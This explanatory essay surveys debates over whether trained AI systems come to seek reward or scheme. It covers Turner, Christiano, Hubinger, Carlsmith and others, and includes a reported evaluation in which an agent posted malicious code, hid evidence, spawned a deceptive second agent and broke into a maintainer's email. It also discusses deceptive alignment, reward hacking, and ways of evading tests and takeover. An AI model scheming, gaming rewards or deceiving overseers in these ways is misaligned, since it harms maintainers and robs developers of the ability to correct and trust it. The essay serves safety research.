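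Larger changes to pretraining can survive later stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, some of them on data that included about 1 percent synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. After identical instruction tuning and DPO, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with positive documents chose the misaligned option in 9 percent of test scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the model without added documents. Before this later training, the model with negative documents had been the worst, at 51 percent compared with 45 for the model without added documents, but it finished better than that model. The starting model therefore affected the result, but the models' initial ranking did not predict their final one. The models were tested on choices between two written options,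 so the results do not show how they would act over a long task.

### When the objective changes during training

A run that moves between objectives may have no single optimum for an endpoint claim to describe. Suppose training alternates between ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², spending time τ on each. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0. After many switches, θ is at tanh(τ/2) at the end of each stage on the first objective, which is about 0.05 when τ is 0.1 and 0.99 when τ is 5. The optimum of the average loss is therefore a good guide to the outcome when switching is rapid, but when stages are long, the last objective almost entirely determines the result.

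Earlier training stages can still affect the result. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) compared two routes to the same final DPO setting, where β again controls how strongly training holds the model near its reference. The first route used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The second used β = 0.02 for 200 steps, then 0.01 for another 200. Over five seeds, the average score on a logic measure was +0.29 for the first route and −0.12 for the second. Because the second route also had twice as many steps, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the earlier setting from that of the extra training.

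The one-number example leaves out that a network that can distinguish between the objectives' tasks can learn a different behavior for each. Switching objectives then need not erase either behavior. The network's test-editing rate could be high on tasks that resemble one stage of training and near zero on tasks that resemble another.

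## The argument that trained systems will seek reward

A *reward-seeker* is a model that chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that reinforcement learning tends to produce an extreme version. In a passage that Turner quotes in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Bostrom wrote that such methods typically create "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal", and that the system tends toward *wireheading* as it becomes more intelligent. Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal and keeping it high instead of doing the task.

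Bostrom had in mind an agent that gradually learns an evaluation function, an estimate of how much future reward each situation or action will bring. A backgammon program learns to rate positions this way. Experience improves the agent's estimates but doesn't change its final goal of maximizing future reward. Once the agent understands the world well enough to see that it could take control of the reward signal, it rates doing so above every other plan.

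The argument combines an endpoint claim, that the policy with the highest possible reward controls the reward signal, with an outcome claim, that intelligent agents made by reinforcement learning will control it. It connects them by assuming that the agent itself searches for whatever earns the most reward. That assumption is reasonable if designers build such a search into the agent and its reward estimates are accurate. But in policy-gradient training, the reward only scales the updates, and the resulting network does not have to predict reward at all. Turner called Bostrom's passage "nonsense". One defense is that the passage describes agents that keep learning during use and plan for the long term, unlike a chatbot trained with a little reinforcement learning.

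Chan, who distinguished "optimized for" from "optimal for", also recalled why people had reasoned from optimal agents. Some researchers thought they had to understand ideal agents before real ones, and global optima are often easier to analyze. Others expected powerful future systems to resemble optimal agents more than they resembled the weak systems of the time. The most impressive systems of the mid-2010s, such as the Go program AlphaGo, searched for actions that scored well on a learned objective, and many people expected advanced AI to work the same way. Pioneers of reinforcement learning also described their algorithms in these terms.

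Chan thinks the case for modeling future AI as optimal agents has weakened since the language model GPT-2, and that policy-gradient training of language models turned out not to fit the picture of built-in search. But Chan also warned against concluding that policy gradients can never produce a system that plans just because they only make rewarded attempts more likely.

### Turner's reply

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A 2023 note limits the argument to policy-gradient methods.

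Turner's main example is a robot that puts trash in a can. Whenever it succeeds, a person presses a button that triggers an update. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the update strengthens computations such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". The robot may later learn what the button does. But no update has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button, so this knowledge gives it no reason to press the button itself. Similarly, if the trash is in a blue room, the robot sees blue walls whenever it succeeds, yet few people would expect it to start pursuing blue walls. Turner's argument is a direction claim about early training, that the updates push toward handling trash and not toward seeking reward.

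The essay also disputes the inference from the endpoint of training to its actual outcome. Convergence theorems assume that the agent tries every action, which real agents don't do. Selection for reward also favors seeking anything that always accompanies reward in training as much as seeking reward itself. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects can all earn the maximum. In that case, the endpoint claim that the best policy seeks reward is false.

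A further argument is that an intelligent agent may avoid rewards that would change what it wants. A robot that wants trash put away can predict that pressing its own button would change its goal and leave trash on the floor, so it avoids the button. In the comments, Turner gave the example of an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. It then encounters a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that getting the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry collector, it may never enter the maze. The blueberry then has no effect on any update, even though the best policy collects it.

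Jacob Cannell objected that an agent that can predict such an update should also be able to predict the reward, and that an agent using existing planning algorithms would go for the blueberry. His objection is probably right for an agent whose plans maximize predicted reward. But Turner's example requires an agent that predicts well and plans according to values it has already learned.

### Christiano's answer

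Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, agreed in a comment on the 2022 essay that gradient descent won't find the optimal policy. But he argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. If model A gets a lower loss than model B, he argued, this is a strong initial reason to expect gradient descent to learn A. Because gradient descent searches locally, it might still fail to find A, but he held that anyone who predicts this has to explain which specific failure would occur and why.

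This premise is weaker than an endpoint claim because it only compares two kinds of model. Neither has to be optimal, and the training run doesn't have to come close to the optimum. The premise also has a good track record. Early in training, GPT-3 presumably used only statistical associations between words. Christiano noted that, by Turner's reasoning, it is hard to see how gradient descent could ever have led it to process their meanings. The result is much less surprising given that a model that processes meanings can achieve lower loss.

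Turner replied that a lower loss may explain why an event should happen without describing the causal chain that produces it. Turner also thought the comparison with GPT-3 was imperfect. In pretraining, the gradient points toward the correct next token whether or not the model would have produced it, while in reinforcement learning the model learns only from what it tries.

A simple calculation shows how far each side's point reaches. Suppose the agent acts as a reward-seeker in a share m of its attempts and focuses on the task in the rest. Let J_R and J_T be the average rewards of the two modes, and give each mode its own logit. Under the exact policy gradient,

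d/dt log[m / (1 − m)] = 2m(1 − m)(J_R − J_T)

If reward-seeking earns more, the right side is positive whenever m is between 0 and 1, as Christiano's argument suggests, but its size depends on m. With a reward difference of 0.01, m takes about 660 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and about 51,000 to rise from 0.001 to 0.5. If m is exactly zero, it never rises. However, real networks do not store motives as separate modes, and gradient descent can assemble new computations from parts that serve other purposes. A missing motive is therefore a reason to expect delay, but the motive may still appear.

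The difference J_R − J_T also has to appear in the attempts the agent makes. Christiano thought it would, because in practice the reward almost never matches the intended task perfectly. Lukas Finnveden developed this point by comparing cases where reward and task agree unless the agent seizes control of the reward with cases where they differ slightly all the time. RLHF is an example of the second, since a model can almost always get slightly more reward by working out which answer the human will rate highest.

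The size of the mismatch matters less here than how often it appears. Seizing control of the reward signal could earn far more reward than doing the task, but an agent that hardly ever tries it will probably never get that reward during a real training run. If raters instead give an extra 0.01 to answers that match their biases, the best policy gains very little, but almost every batch contains evidence about what raters prefer. Finnveden's point supports a direction claim throughout training, whereas the wireheading argument depends on a rare event with a huge reward.

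The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that training favors a policy with slightly higher reward only if other things are equal. Regularization, which discourages some solutions regardless of reward, could favor a policy that always gets slightly less reward. Byrnes also thought that an agent whose first successes fit both "complete the task" and "get reward" might develop either goal or both, and that it is hard to predict which. Richard Ngo added that incomplete exploration could leave an agent with other goals long before training converges.

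Finnveden's small differences also don't determine the agent's motive. An agent can get the extra 0.01 by predicting the rating or by acquiring a habit, such as sounding confident. To conclude that the gradient mainly strengthens reward-seeking, we need a reason to think that a general motive does better than a collection of habits.

### From "not at first" to "not at the end"

Turner's main argument is about how updates affect an agent that doesn't yet think about reward, while the conclusion is about what agents will eventually value. To some extent, the argument infers the second from the first, but the absence of a push toward reward-seeking at the starting weights doesn't rule out a push after a thousand updates, when the agent can predict its ratings.

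In the comments, Turner gave a reason why the early pattern might continue. An agent learning to leave a maze needs to distinguish exits from walls, so updates should build features for that. It has no similar need to represent the computer register that stores its reward. This is plausible as long as reaching the exit and getting the reward always coincide. If one often happens without the other, the agent scores higher with features that predict the reward than with features that only detect exits.

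The goal-preservation argument concerns later training, so the essay doesn't rely entirely on the first updates. But the argument also assumes that the agent acquires a stable goal before it understands its training, wants to keep that goal, can foresee which actions would change it, and can avoid those actions. Avoiding one maze may be easy. With Finnveden's small differences, though, the agent would have to forgo a little reward on almost every task, and some of its varied attempts would score higher by chance and push it toward taking that reward. Alternatively, it could earn the reward deliberately to protect its goal, as a schemer would.

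Turner is more cautious elsewhere in the essay. He says we can't rule out agents that strongly value reward, and he expects intelligent agents to value it as a weaker, secondary goal. Byrnes would have said that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward. Turner's arguments support that weaker claim, but the confident prediction that reward will not become the main goal needs the extra premises.

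The training method also doesn't determine whether a system will seek reward, because a policy-gradient method can produce a network that itself learns from reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A network with no memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. A network that receives its recent rewards as input, and trains on many such switches, can learn to change levers after a few failures, and can still do so once its weights are fixed. The second network tracks reward, but nothing in the experiment shows that it would prefer reward to completing some other task.

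In 2025, Turner withdrew one of the original arguments. He had argued that reward-seeking must develop early in reinforcement learning to become an agent's main goal, but that agents at that stage haven't yet learned about reward. Before reinforcement learning begins, however, language models have already been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. Thoughts about reward may therefore occur in early attempts, and updates can strengthen them. In the calculation above, m starts above zero. Turner had acknowledged in the 2022 essay that he didn't analyze the effect of pretraining.

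Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than in 2022, partly because a model may have learned the stereotype that smart AI systems want reward and may act on it. This removes one obstacle to the argument, but some initial tendency to seek reward isn't enough to predict the final model. Turner still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a model that tries to influence its reward signal and chooses reward over completing the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied situations.

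### The evolution analogy

Evolution selected humans for *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives pass on, yet few people make this their aim. Turner used this as a counterexample to the inference from "training selects for reward" to "the trained agent pursues reward". If selecting for X always produced something that pursues X, humans would pursue genetic fitness. The example refutes the general rule but doesn't show how often it fails.

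Christiano replied that humans do have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful descendants, and that further selection would make it stronger. This is a direction claim, and it is compatible with Turner's point about how humans have turned out so far. The two also disagreed about learning within a lifetime. Turner argued that people who care more about dogs than about pleasure show that a brain can learn from reward without making reward its main goal. Christiano considered this weak evidence because human brains seem to do much more than reinforcement learning.

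Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the evolution analogy to argue that AI is dangerous. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that humans use contraception even though evolution optimized them for reproduction, and infer that gradient descent won't reliably give AI systems the goals their developers want. Turner uses the same example to challenge a different prediction of disaster. Both arguments rely on the claim that the training objective does not determine the trained system's goal. Turner needs only that claim to reject an inference, but Yudkowsky and Soares also need AI training to resemble evolution closely enough that developers can't fix the problem.

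Some critics think selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders, like AI developers, choose which behavior to favor and in what environment, and dogs have become fairly good companions. Gradient descent also adjusts every weight in a useful direction instead of relying on random mutations. Genes never encoded a concept of genetic fitness for evolution to turn into a desire, while a language model can represent complex ideas such as what its developers want.

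The last difference weakens the analogy for both sides. A model that can represent what its developers want can also represent what its grader will reward, so training could strengthen either concept. Humans' failure to pursue genetic fitness is therefore weaker evidence that models won't seek reward, and also weaker evidence that they won't adopt the goals their developers intend.

### Cheating on the task and valuing the reward

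When language models began to exploit their tests, people asked Turner whether this proved the 2022 essay wrong. Turner answered in 2025 that the term "reward hacking" covers two different things. In *specification gaming*, the model finds an unintended solution, for example by writing the expected test outputs directly into its code. In *reward optimization*, the model tries to increase reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it. The essay was about reward optimization, and Turner considers nearly all observed cheating to be specification gaming.

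A rising rate of test-editing therefore doesn't show that an agent has come to value reward, and the agent's written reasoning may not settle the question either. An agent that writes "To get higher reward, I should edit this file" may value reward, but it may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating how AI systems talk in stories, or seeking reward as a step toward some other goal.

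Turner and Christiano therefore disagree partly because they are predicting different properties. Turner's definition requires an agent to reliably give up the task for reward. Christiano's argument also covers an agent that predicts what will score well and acts on that prediction. Such an agent could be dangerous even if it would never overwrite its reward function, and Turner's arguments are weaker against it than against the extreme case.

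### Selection combined with a prior

Mallen and Shlegeris tried to combine these views in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat a model's decisions as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that affect its actions. The more a pattern causes behavior that gets the pattern selected, the more influence training gives it. A *motivation* is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to a certain result.

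The argument uses a diagram of causes and effects to judge how strongly training selects for a motivation. For a coding agent, the actions affect the tests and the score from a reward model, which together determine the reward. The reward determines which patterns have influence when people use the final model. How much influence a motivation gains can depend on which actions are available. A pattern that seeks a high number in the reward log will gain influence if the best way to get one is to pass the tests. It gains none by editing the log if the edit doesn't change the reward used in training.

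Three kinds of motivation can be maximally fit in this simple diagram. *Fitness-seekers* want influence over the final model's behavior, or a close cause of that influence, such as reward. Schemers want something that such influence would help them achieve. A suitable mixture of narrower motivations, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a "kludge", can also produce the highest-scoring behavior without any general aim. If the reward is flawed, the motivations that developers intended are less fit than these. So far, this is an endpoint analysis in which all three are equally fit.

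The model also includes an argument about updates that helps choose among them. When an agent enters a new environment, it may have no habit that fits, but it may know what would earn reward there. An update then strengthens the general motive that led it to act on this knowledge. Over many environments, this motive can be strengthened more than any single habit, much as language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing each text. This may answer the problem of the confident-sounding habit. The argument is weaker if developers use only a few reward functions, because a few habits may then be enough. An update can also change a belief instead of a motive, so that the agent comes to think its developers want it to exploit faulty tests.

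Mallen and Shlegeris combine selection with an *implicit prior*, which covers everything besides selection that makes a motivation more or less likely. Its sources include pretraining and a preference for motivations that are simple to represent or quick to apply. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this combination to Bayesian inference, in which the *posterior* probability of a hypothesis depends on both its prior probability and how much the evidence favors it. A forecaster should use the posterior instead of picking the motivation that selection favors most.

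An invented example shows why. Suppose each round of selection multiplies the weight of reward-seeking by 100, of a mixture of habits by 20, and of the intended motivation by 10. After each round, we rescale the weights so they add up to 100 percent.

| Motivation | Prior | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5% | 91% |
| Mixture of habits | 30% | 46% | 60% | 9% |
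| Intended motivation | 69.9% | 53% | 35% | 0.6% |

Reward-seeking is the fittest motivation from the start and gains the most in every round, but it is still the least likely of the three after two rounds. At that point, the endpoint claim and the direction claim about it are both true, but the corresponding outcome claim is false. After five rounds, the prior hardly matters. Turner and Christiano disagree partly about how far along such a table real training goes.

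Mallen and Shlegeris expect even dangerously capable systems to fall short of maximally fit behavior. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying exploits that would have earned more reward. The Bayesian comparison also fails if early events strongly affect later ones. If training penalizes an agent a few times for a crude exploit, it may never try the subtle version that would have succeeded. The relative advantages of the motivations then change as the agent changes, so no fixed set of multipliers describes the run. Mallen and Shlegeris consider such path dependence somewhat plausible and think their model would help little if it were strong.

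A 2026 clarification stressed why motives matter even when they lead to the same behavior in training. In a new setting, a system that exploits tests out of habit may do nothing unusual, while a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward. The clarification also identified a major omission. Advanced systems may change their own motivations by thinking about them, or by passing ideas to one another as human cultures do, and this could matter more than selection during training. An outcome claim about the weights at the end of a training run may then not describe the system after months of use.

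### Other motives close to reward

If reward-seeking is plausible because it is simple and works in many tasks, the same reasoning supports several similar motives. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up from an AI safety organization, the classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward. A second type wants a high *return* on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

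G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Policy-gradient methods can use this sum to decide how strongly to reinforce the action at time t. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action has the same return as the whole episode, so the two motives lead to identical behavior in training. They could still differ in risk, because an agent that cares about an entire long episode might have time to carry out a plan to seize power, while one action is rarely enough for that. A third type, the *influence-seeker*, wants to remain in the model that developers deploy and will give up reward if necessary.

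Developers could try to distinguish reward-seekers from influence-seekers with an "honest test". They would truthfully offer the model control over its own training in an isolated environment and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept, because it cares only about the current episode. An influence-seeker would decline, since accepting could stop developers from deploying it. Once developers reject models that fail such tests, reward-seeking is no longer maximally fit.

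Training against the test could make the problem harder to see. The updates might reduce reward-seeking, but they might also teach the model to disbelieve the offer or to seek influence instead. The direction claim that each round of training makes models accept the offer less often could then be true even if the outcome were more dangerous. Redwood Research therefore suggests that developers keep some evidence about misalignment out of training, although competition may tempt them to train against it anyway.

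### Christiano's 2026 warning

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and humans have no realistic way to stop them. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview that month, Christiano put the chance for the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

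These are claims about outcomes, and they depend on much more than how a gradient update works, including how quickly AI improves and whether governments intervene. The part about training resembles Christiano's 2022 argument. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, summarizes the concern that training encourages models to get high scores instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

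One of Christiano's examples came from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code. Field adds that the first agent broke into the maintainer's email. The agent deceived people to achieve a result, but this does not show that it valued reward, since an agent determined to complete the challenge could have acted the same way.

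Better graders would reduce the advantage of predicting the score over doing the task, which would weaken the push that Christiano and Finnveden described. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

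## Arguments about whether training produces schemers

A schemer can earn the same reward as a model that shares its developers' goals. We therefore can't predict from reward alone which one training will produce, so people on both sides argue from the path training takes or from other features of the finished models.

### Hubinger's two analyses

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compared three kinds of model that understand what the developers want and score perfectly in training. An *internally aligned* model has the developers' objective as its own goal. A *corrigibly aligned* model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A *deceptively aligned* model, which is a schemer, has some other long-term goal and behaves well so that training won't change that goal. Hubinger illustrated these with Buck Shlegeris's analogy about people who follow the Bible. Jesus already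 shares God's values, Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal wants to stay out of hell.

The first analysis assumes high path dependence and compares the steps toward each kind of model. Every path begins with a model that has *proxies*, rough goals that usually agree with the intended one. In one experiment, an agent was supposed to get a gold coin that always lay at the right edge of the screen, and it learned to go right.

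To become internally aligned, a model would need perfect proxies before it understood that it was in training. Hubinger considers this unlikely because improving a proxy brings diminishing returns. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (Xu, 2020) gives an earlier version of the argument, in which the benefit of improving a proxy further has fallen by 99 percent once the proxy agrees with the objective in 99 percent of cases. Gradient descent will therefore improve the proxies and the model's general knowledge at the same time, and the model will probably learn about its training while its proxies are still flawed.

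At that point the model knows more about what the developers want than its proxies reflect, and training can raise performance by connecting this knowledge to the model's actions. Training could replace the proxies with a pointer to the knowledge, which would make the model corrigibly aligned. But a pointer can be slightly wrong in many ways, just as a duckling might follow the first thing it sees instead of its mother, and each error takes more training to correct. Training could instead turn the proxies into long-term goals. A model that wants gold coins forever, and knows how training works, can figure out that it should do what the developers want for now.

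Hubinger thinks the path to a schemer is shorter, because a single modification gives the model the best performance its knowledge allows. Afterward, the model scores the same whatever its long-term goal is, so reward no longer changes that goal. Hubinger describes the goals as "crystallized", except for changes due to regularization.

The second analysis assumes low path dependence and compares finished models. Hubinger divides each into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. Internally aligned models, corrigibly aligned models and schemers need about the same world model and search procedure, so they differ mainly in how much information their objectives take to specify. An internally aligned model must store everything the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned model must store an accurate pointer to it. A schemer needs only some long-term goal, which can be very simple.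 The schemer's advantage should therefore grow as the developers' objective becomes more complicated.

Schemers are slower, because they must reason from their own goal to the conclusion that they should behave well. Hubinger doubts that this disadvantage will prevent scheming, since developers build larger models to get better performance from extra computation.

Both analyses led Hubinger to expect schemers by default. In the comments, Hubinger estimated a roughly 90 percent chance that endlessly scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments would eventually produce a schemer, and a roughly 70 percent chance that endlessly scaling up pretraining would. These are outcome claims, but for runs of unlimited length.

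### Why reasoning about steps might stop applying

One commenter on the talk asked why low path dependence should weaken the first analysis. If gradient descent takes the steepest route and that route leads to a schemer, the commenter reasoned, this seems equally true whether path dependence is high or low. Another reader answered that training could still take that route, but that passing through a schemer would be little evidence of where training ends. Training might go on to find a corrigibly aligned model, depending on factors such as how many models of each kind exist.

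In a separate exchange, a commenter pointed out that the path analysis assumes training does not move between models with equal loss. When asked which analysis was more robust, Hubinger chose the one about finished models, because it relies on simplicity and speed, which researchers understand fairly well, and doesn't require them to track a complicated sequence of events.

The path analysis consists of gradient-direction claims, and it predicts the outcome of training only if a schemer remains a schemer once it appears. The analysis of finished models is an endpoint claim about which of several tied models is best by a further criterion, such as simplicity. It predicts the outcome only if training continues long enough for that criterion to determine which model results.

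These conditions conflict. A schemer's goal stays crystallized only if regularization is too weak or too slow to change it, whereas the simplicity argument applies only if regularization, or some similar pressure, is strong enough to favor some models over others with the same reward. Hubinger avoids a contradiction by offering the analyses as alternatives. If both are correct, we should expect schemers in either kind of world, but we can't count both as reasons to expect a schemer from the same run.

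### The "nearest max-reward goal" argument

Carlsmith also separates arguments about the path of training from arguments about the final properties of models, and describes two ways the path could lead to scheming. In one, a model acquires an ambitious long-term goal for unrelated reasons and later realizes that behaving well in training would serve it. No update has to reward scheming while the goal is forming, but the origin of the goal still has to be explained, and Carlsmith considers this one of the weaker parts of the story. Curiosity and power-seeking are useful in many episodes, but training rewards them only for what they achieve within an episode.

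Developers can also penalize power-seeking before the model has *situational awareness*, meaning that it knows it is a model in training and how the training works. But they may not think of every goal they need to penalize, and a pretrained model may be close to situational awareness from the start. If a suitable long-term goal survives until the model gains situational awareness, this argument still gives a good reason to worry about scheming.

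In Carlsmith's other story, gradient descent creates the long-term goal because of the reward that scheming brings. The argument runs as follows:

1. When the model becomes situationally aware, its goal does not yet earn the maximum reward that its abilities allow.
2. By then, the model knows enough to scheme.
3. The easiest way for gradient descent to give it maximum reward is to make it a schemer.
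4. So gradient descent makes it a schemer.

The first premise describes a model partway through training. It is plausible, but developers can try to make it false. To do so, they would have to give the model a harmless goal that already earns maximum reward, or a goal so close to a harmless one of that kind that training gets there before it produces a schemer. Keeping schemer-like goals out of the model would not be enough. The second premise is true almost by definition, since situational awareness includes the knowledge a schemer needs.

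The third premise is the hard one. Carlsmith uses "easiest" to mean the change that gradient descent would actually make, so the premise is a direction claim. One reason to believe it is that schemer-like goals are common. Almost any goal has a version with no time limit, so at least one such version may be close to the model's current goal. Carlsmith compares this to living within ten miles of ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. This inference is weaker if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighborhood. Goals that lead to scheming may be similarly clustered far away, because a model whose goals concern only the current episode would need a longer time horizon to have any of them.

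Non-schemer goals also have an advantage, because earlier training has already moved the model toward them. If a model's goal is to get round gold objects in the current episode, only a small correction is needed to change that goal to getting gold coins in the current episode. The advantage may be larger if the model has no separate goal component and its behavior instead comes from many entangled habits, all focused on the current episode. Redirecting all of these habits toward the distant future seems harder than adjusting them slightly.

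Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if training continues until the model earns close to maximum reward. Training can stop earlier, while the model still has its imperfect proxy. Carlsmith finds the argument worrying but not decisive. The argument shows that a schemer could be among the nearest high-reward models, but whether training moves toward one depends on whether the first small step in that direction increases reward.

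### The gold-coin example

In Hubinger's example, a model that wants gold coins in the current episode becomes one that wants them for all time. Removing the time limit produces a schemer that earns high reward. But gradient descent follows the effect of very small changes, rather than comparing the old model with the finished schemer. The schemer's high reward therefore doesn't show that a slightly longer time horizon would earn more than the current one. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection.

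A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the agent discounts coins by a factor γ for each episode it has to wait. At γ = 0 it cares only about the current episode, and at γ = 1 it cares about all episodes equally. Doing what the developers want in this episode costs the agent one coin, and protects its chance to collect a million coins after training ends, 1,000 episodes from now. Obeying is worthwhile if

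γ^1000 × 1,000,000 > 1

which requires γ to be above about 0.986. An agent that always picks the better option disobeys at every value below that, so raising γ slightly has no effect on its reward. If the agent's choices are partly random, a longer horizon can help a little, but raising γ from 0.90 to 0.91 increases the value of obeying by only about 10^−35 coins. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases that value from 0.002 coins to 43. The gradient toward scheming is strong near the threshold and practically zero where the agent starts.

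The usual reply is that a network has billions of weights, so there may be a smooth route that doesn't involve gradually lengthening the horizon. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out. Hubinger described one possible mechanism when an audience member asked whether training could gradually replace proxies with a pointer. He said a new circuit could form alongside the old proxies and slowly replace them as it proved more successful.

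The same could happen with gold coins. Suppose pretraining on human writing has already given the network a complete long-term planner, which controls a share m of its decisions. Each increase in m makes the agent obey a little more often and earn a little more reward, even though slightly extending the original goal's time horizon would not have helped. As with reward-seeking, progress would be slow if m started small and impossible if it started at zero. A smooth route is harder to find if training also has to build the reasoning that leads from the long-term goal to obedience.

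With this repair, the example supports a conditional direction claim. If a long-term planner already controls some decisions and earns more reward than the proxies, updates will tend to strengthen it. They will also strengthen any other circuit that does equally well. One commenter on Hubinger's talk argued that a model that fully represents the training objective could adopt it as a goal at least as easily as it could make its existing goals longer-term.

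### Counting the models that score well

Arguments about a model's final properties omit the path training takes to reach them. One example is what Carlsmith calls the "strict counting argument". According to this argument, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers, so we should expect training to select a schemer.

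This is an endpoint argument, and it accepts from the outset that some non-schemers do equally well. Getting from there to a prediction requires a premise about how training chooses among models with the same score. We can write the odds of a schemer as

odds = (N_S / N_N) × (w_S / w_N)

where N_S and N_N are the numbers of high-reward schemers and non-schemers, and w_S and w_N are the average chances that training produces any particular one of each. The strict argument assumes that w_S and w_N are equal.

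Carlsmith doubts this assumption. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, but each gradient step could cut the remaining possibilities in half. A hundred extra steps would then overcome the difference in numbers, and a large run may have more than a million. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the many ways a model could become a schemer are enough to give the possibility substantial weight, unless we have a reason to think training avoids it.

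In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always memorize their training data and fail on anything new. They use the example of a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong, but the network learned to add. Networks can represent the bad functions too. When other researchers rewarded networks for failing on new data, they got networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere.

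Belrose and Pope trace the counting argument's error to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no other information. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities, and Belrose and Pope see no division that justifies the counting argument. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

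The addition example shows that training strongly favors some functions over others, so w cannot be equal for all of them, but we can't infer from it whether w is larger for schemers or for non-schemers. Carlsmith made this point in a comment on the essay. If Bob chose golf in a city with many more movie theaters than golf courses, we learn something about his taste in leisure but very little about his taste in restaurants. To infer that training avoids schemers from the fact that it avoids memorization, we need some property that training favors and schemers lack.

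Belrose and Pope suggest two premises. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower networks, which would have trouble with the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. Both premises are of the right kind, but the essay only sketches them. The first is weaker for models that write out long reasoning, because they can spread a chain of inferences over many tokens.

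### Simplicity as a rule for counting

Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that they should have counted programs instead of functions. If coin flips set the bits of a program, and the first n bits determine what it does, those n bits come up with probability 2^−n, so programs that need fewer bits are more likely. A rule for addition takes fewer bits than a list of memorized answers, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks will generalize.

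The reply then applies the same method to objectives. Let a be the number of bits needed to specify the aligned objective, l the number needed to make an objective long-term, and b the number needed to say which long-term objective it is. A schemer can have any values for the b bits, so the total probabilities are

aligned: 2^−a, schemers: 2^−l

For example, let a = 25, l = 10 and b = 30. Any particular schemer needs 40 bits and is much less likely than the aligned model. But there are 2^30 such schemers, and together they are 2^15, or about 33,000, times as likely as the aligned model.

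One of the essay's two writers responded that this builds in a strong preference for short programs and so isn't indifference, and that there is little reason to expect neural networks to follow a rule derived from abstract computers. Hubinger agreed that real training does not select purely for simplicity, but considered assuming it does a reasonable first approximation, since networks mostly don't overfit.

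The result also depends on l being smaller than a. One commenter on Hubinger's talk argues that a schemer's world model must already contain a full description of what the developers want, because the schemer couldn't act on it otherwise. An aligned model could then use a short pointer to that description, so a might be no larger than l. On the other side, Xu argues that "care about apples" is a simpler goal than "care about apples in this episode but not in others", so a long-term goal may need no extra bits. Nobody knows how a large network would encode either goal.

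The simplicity argument therefore supports a conditional endpoint claim. If training selects among equally rewarded models mainly by description length, and a long-term goal is shorter to specify than an aligned one, then training favors a schemer. Hubinger said that a 10-bit disadvantage for non-schemers might be easy to overcome, but that a 10,000-bit disadvantage could require a fundamental change in how developers train models.

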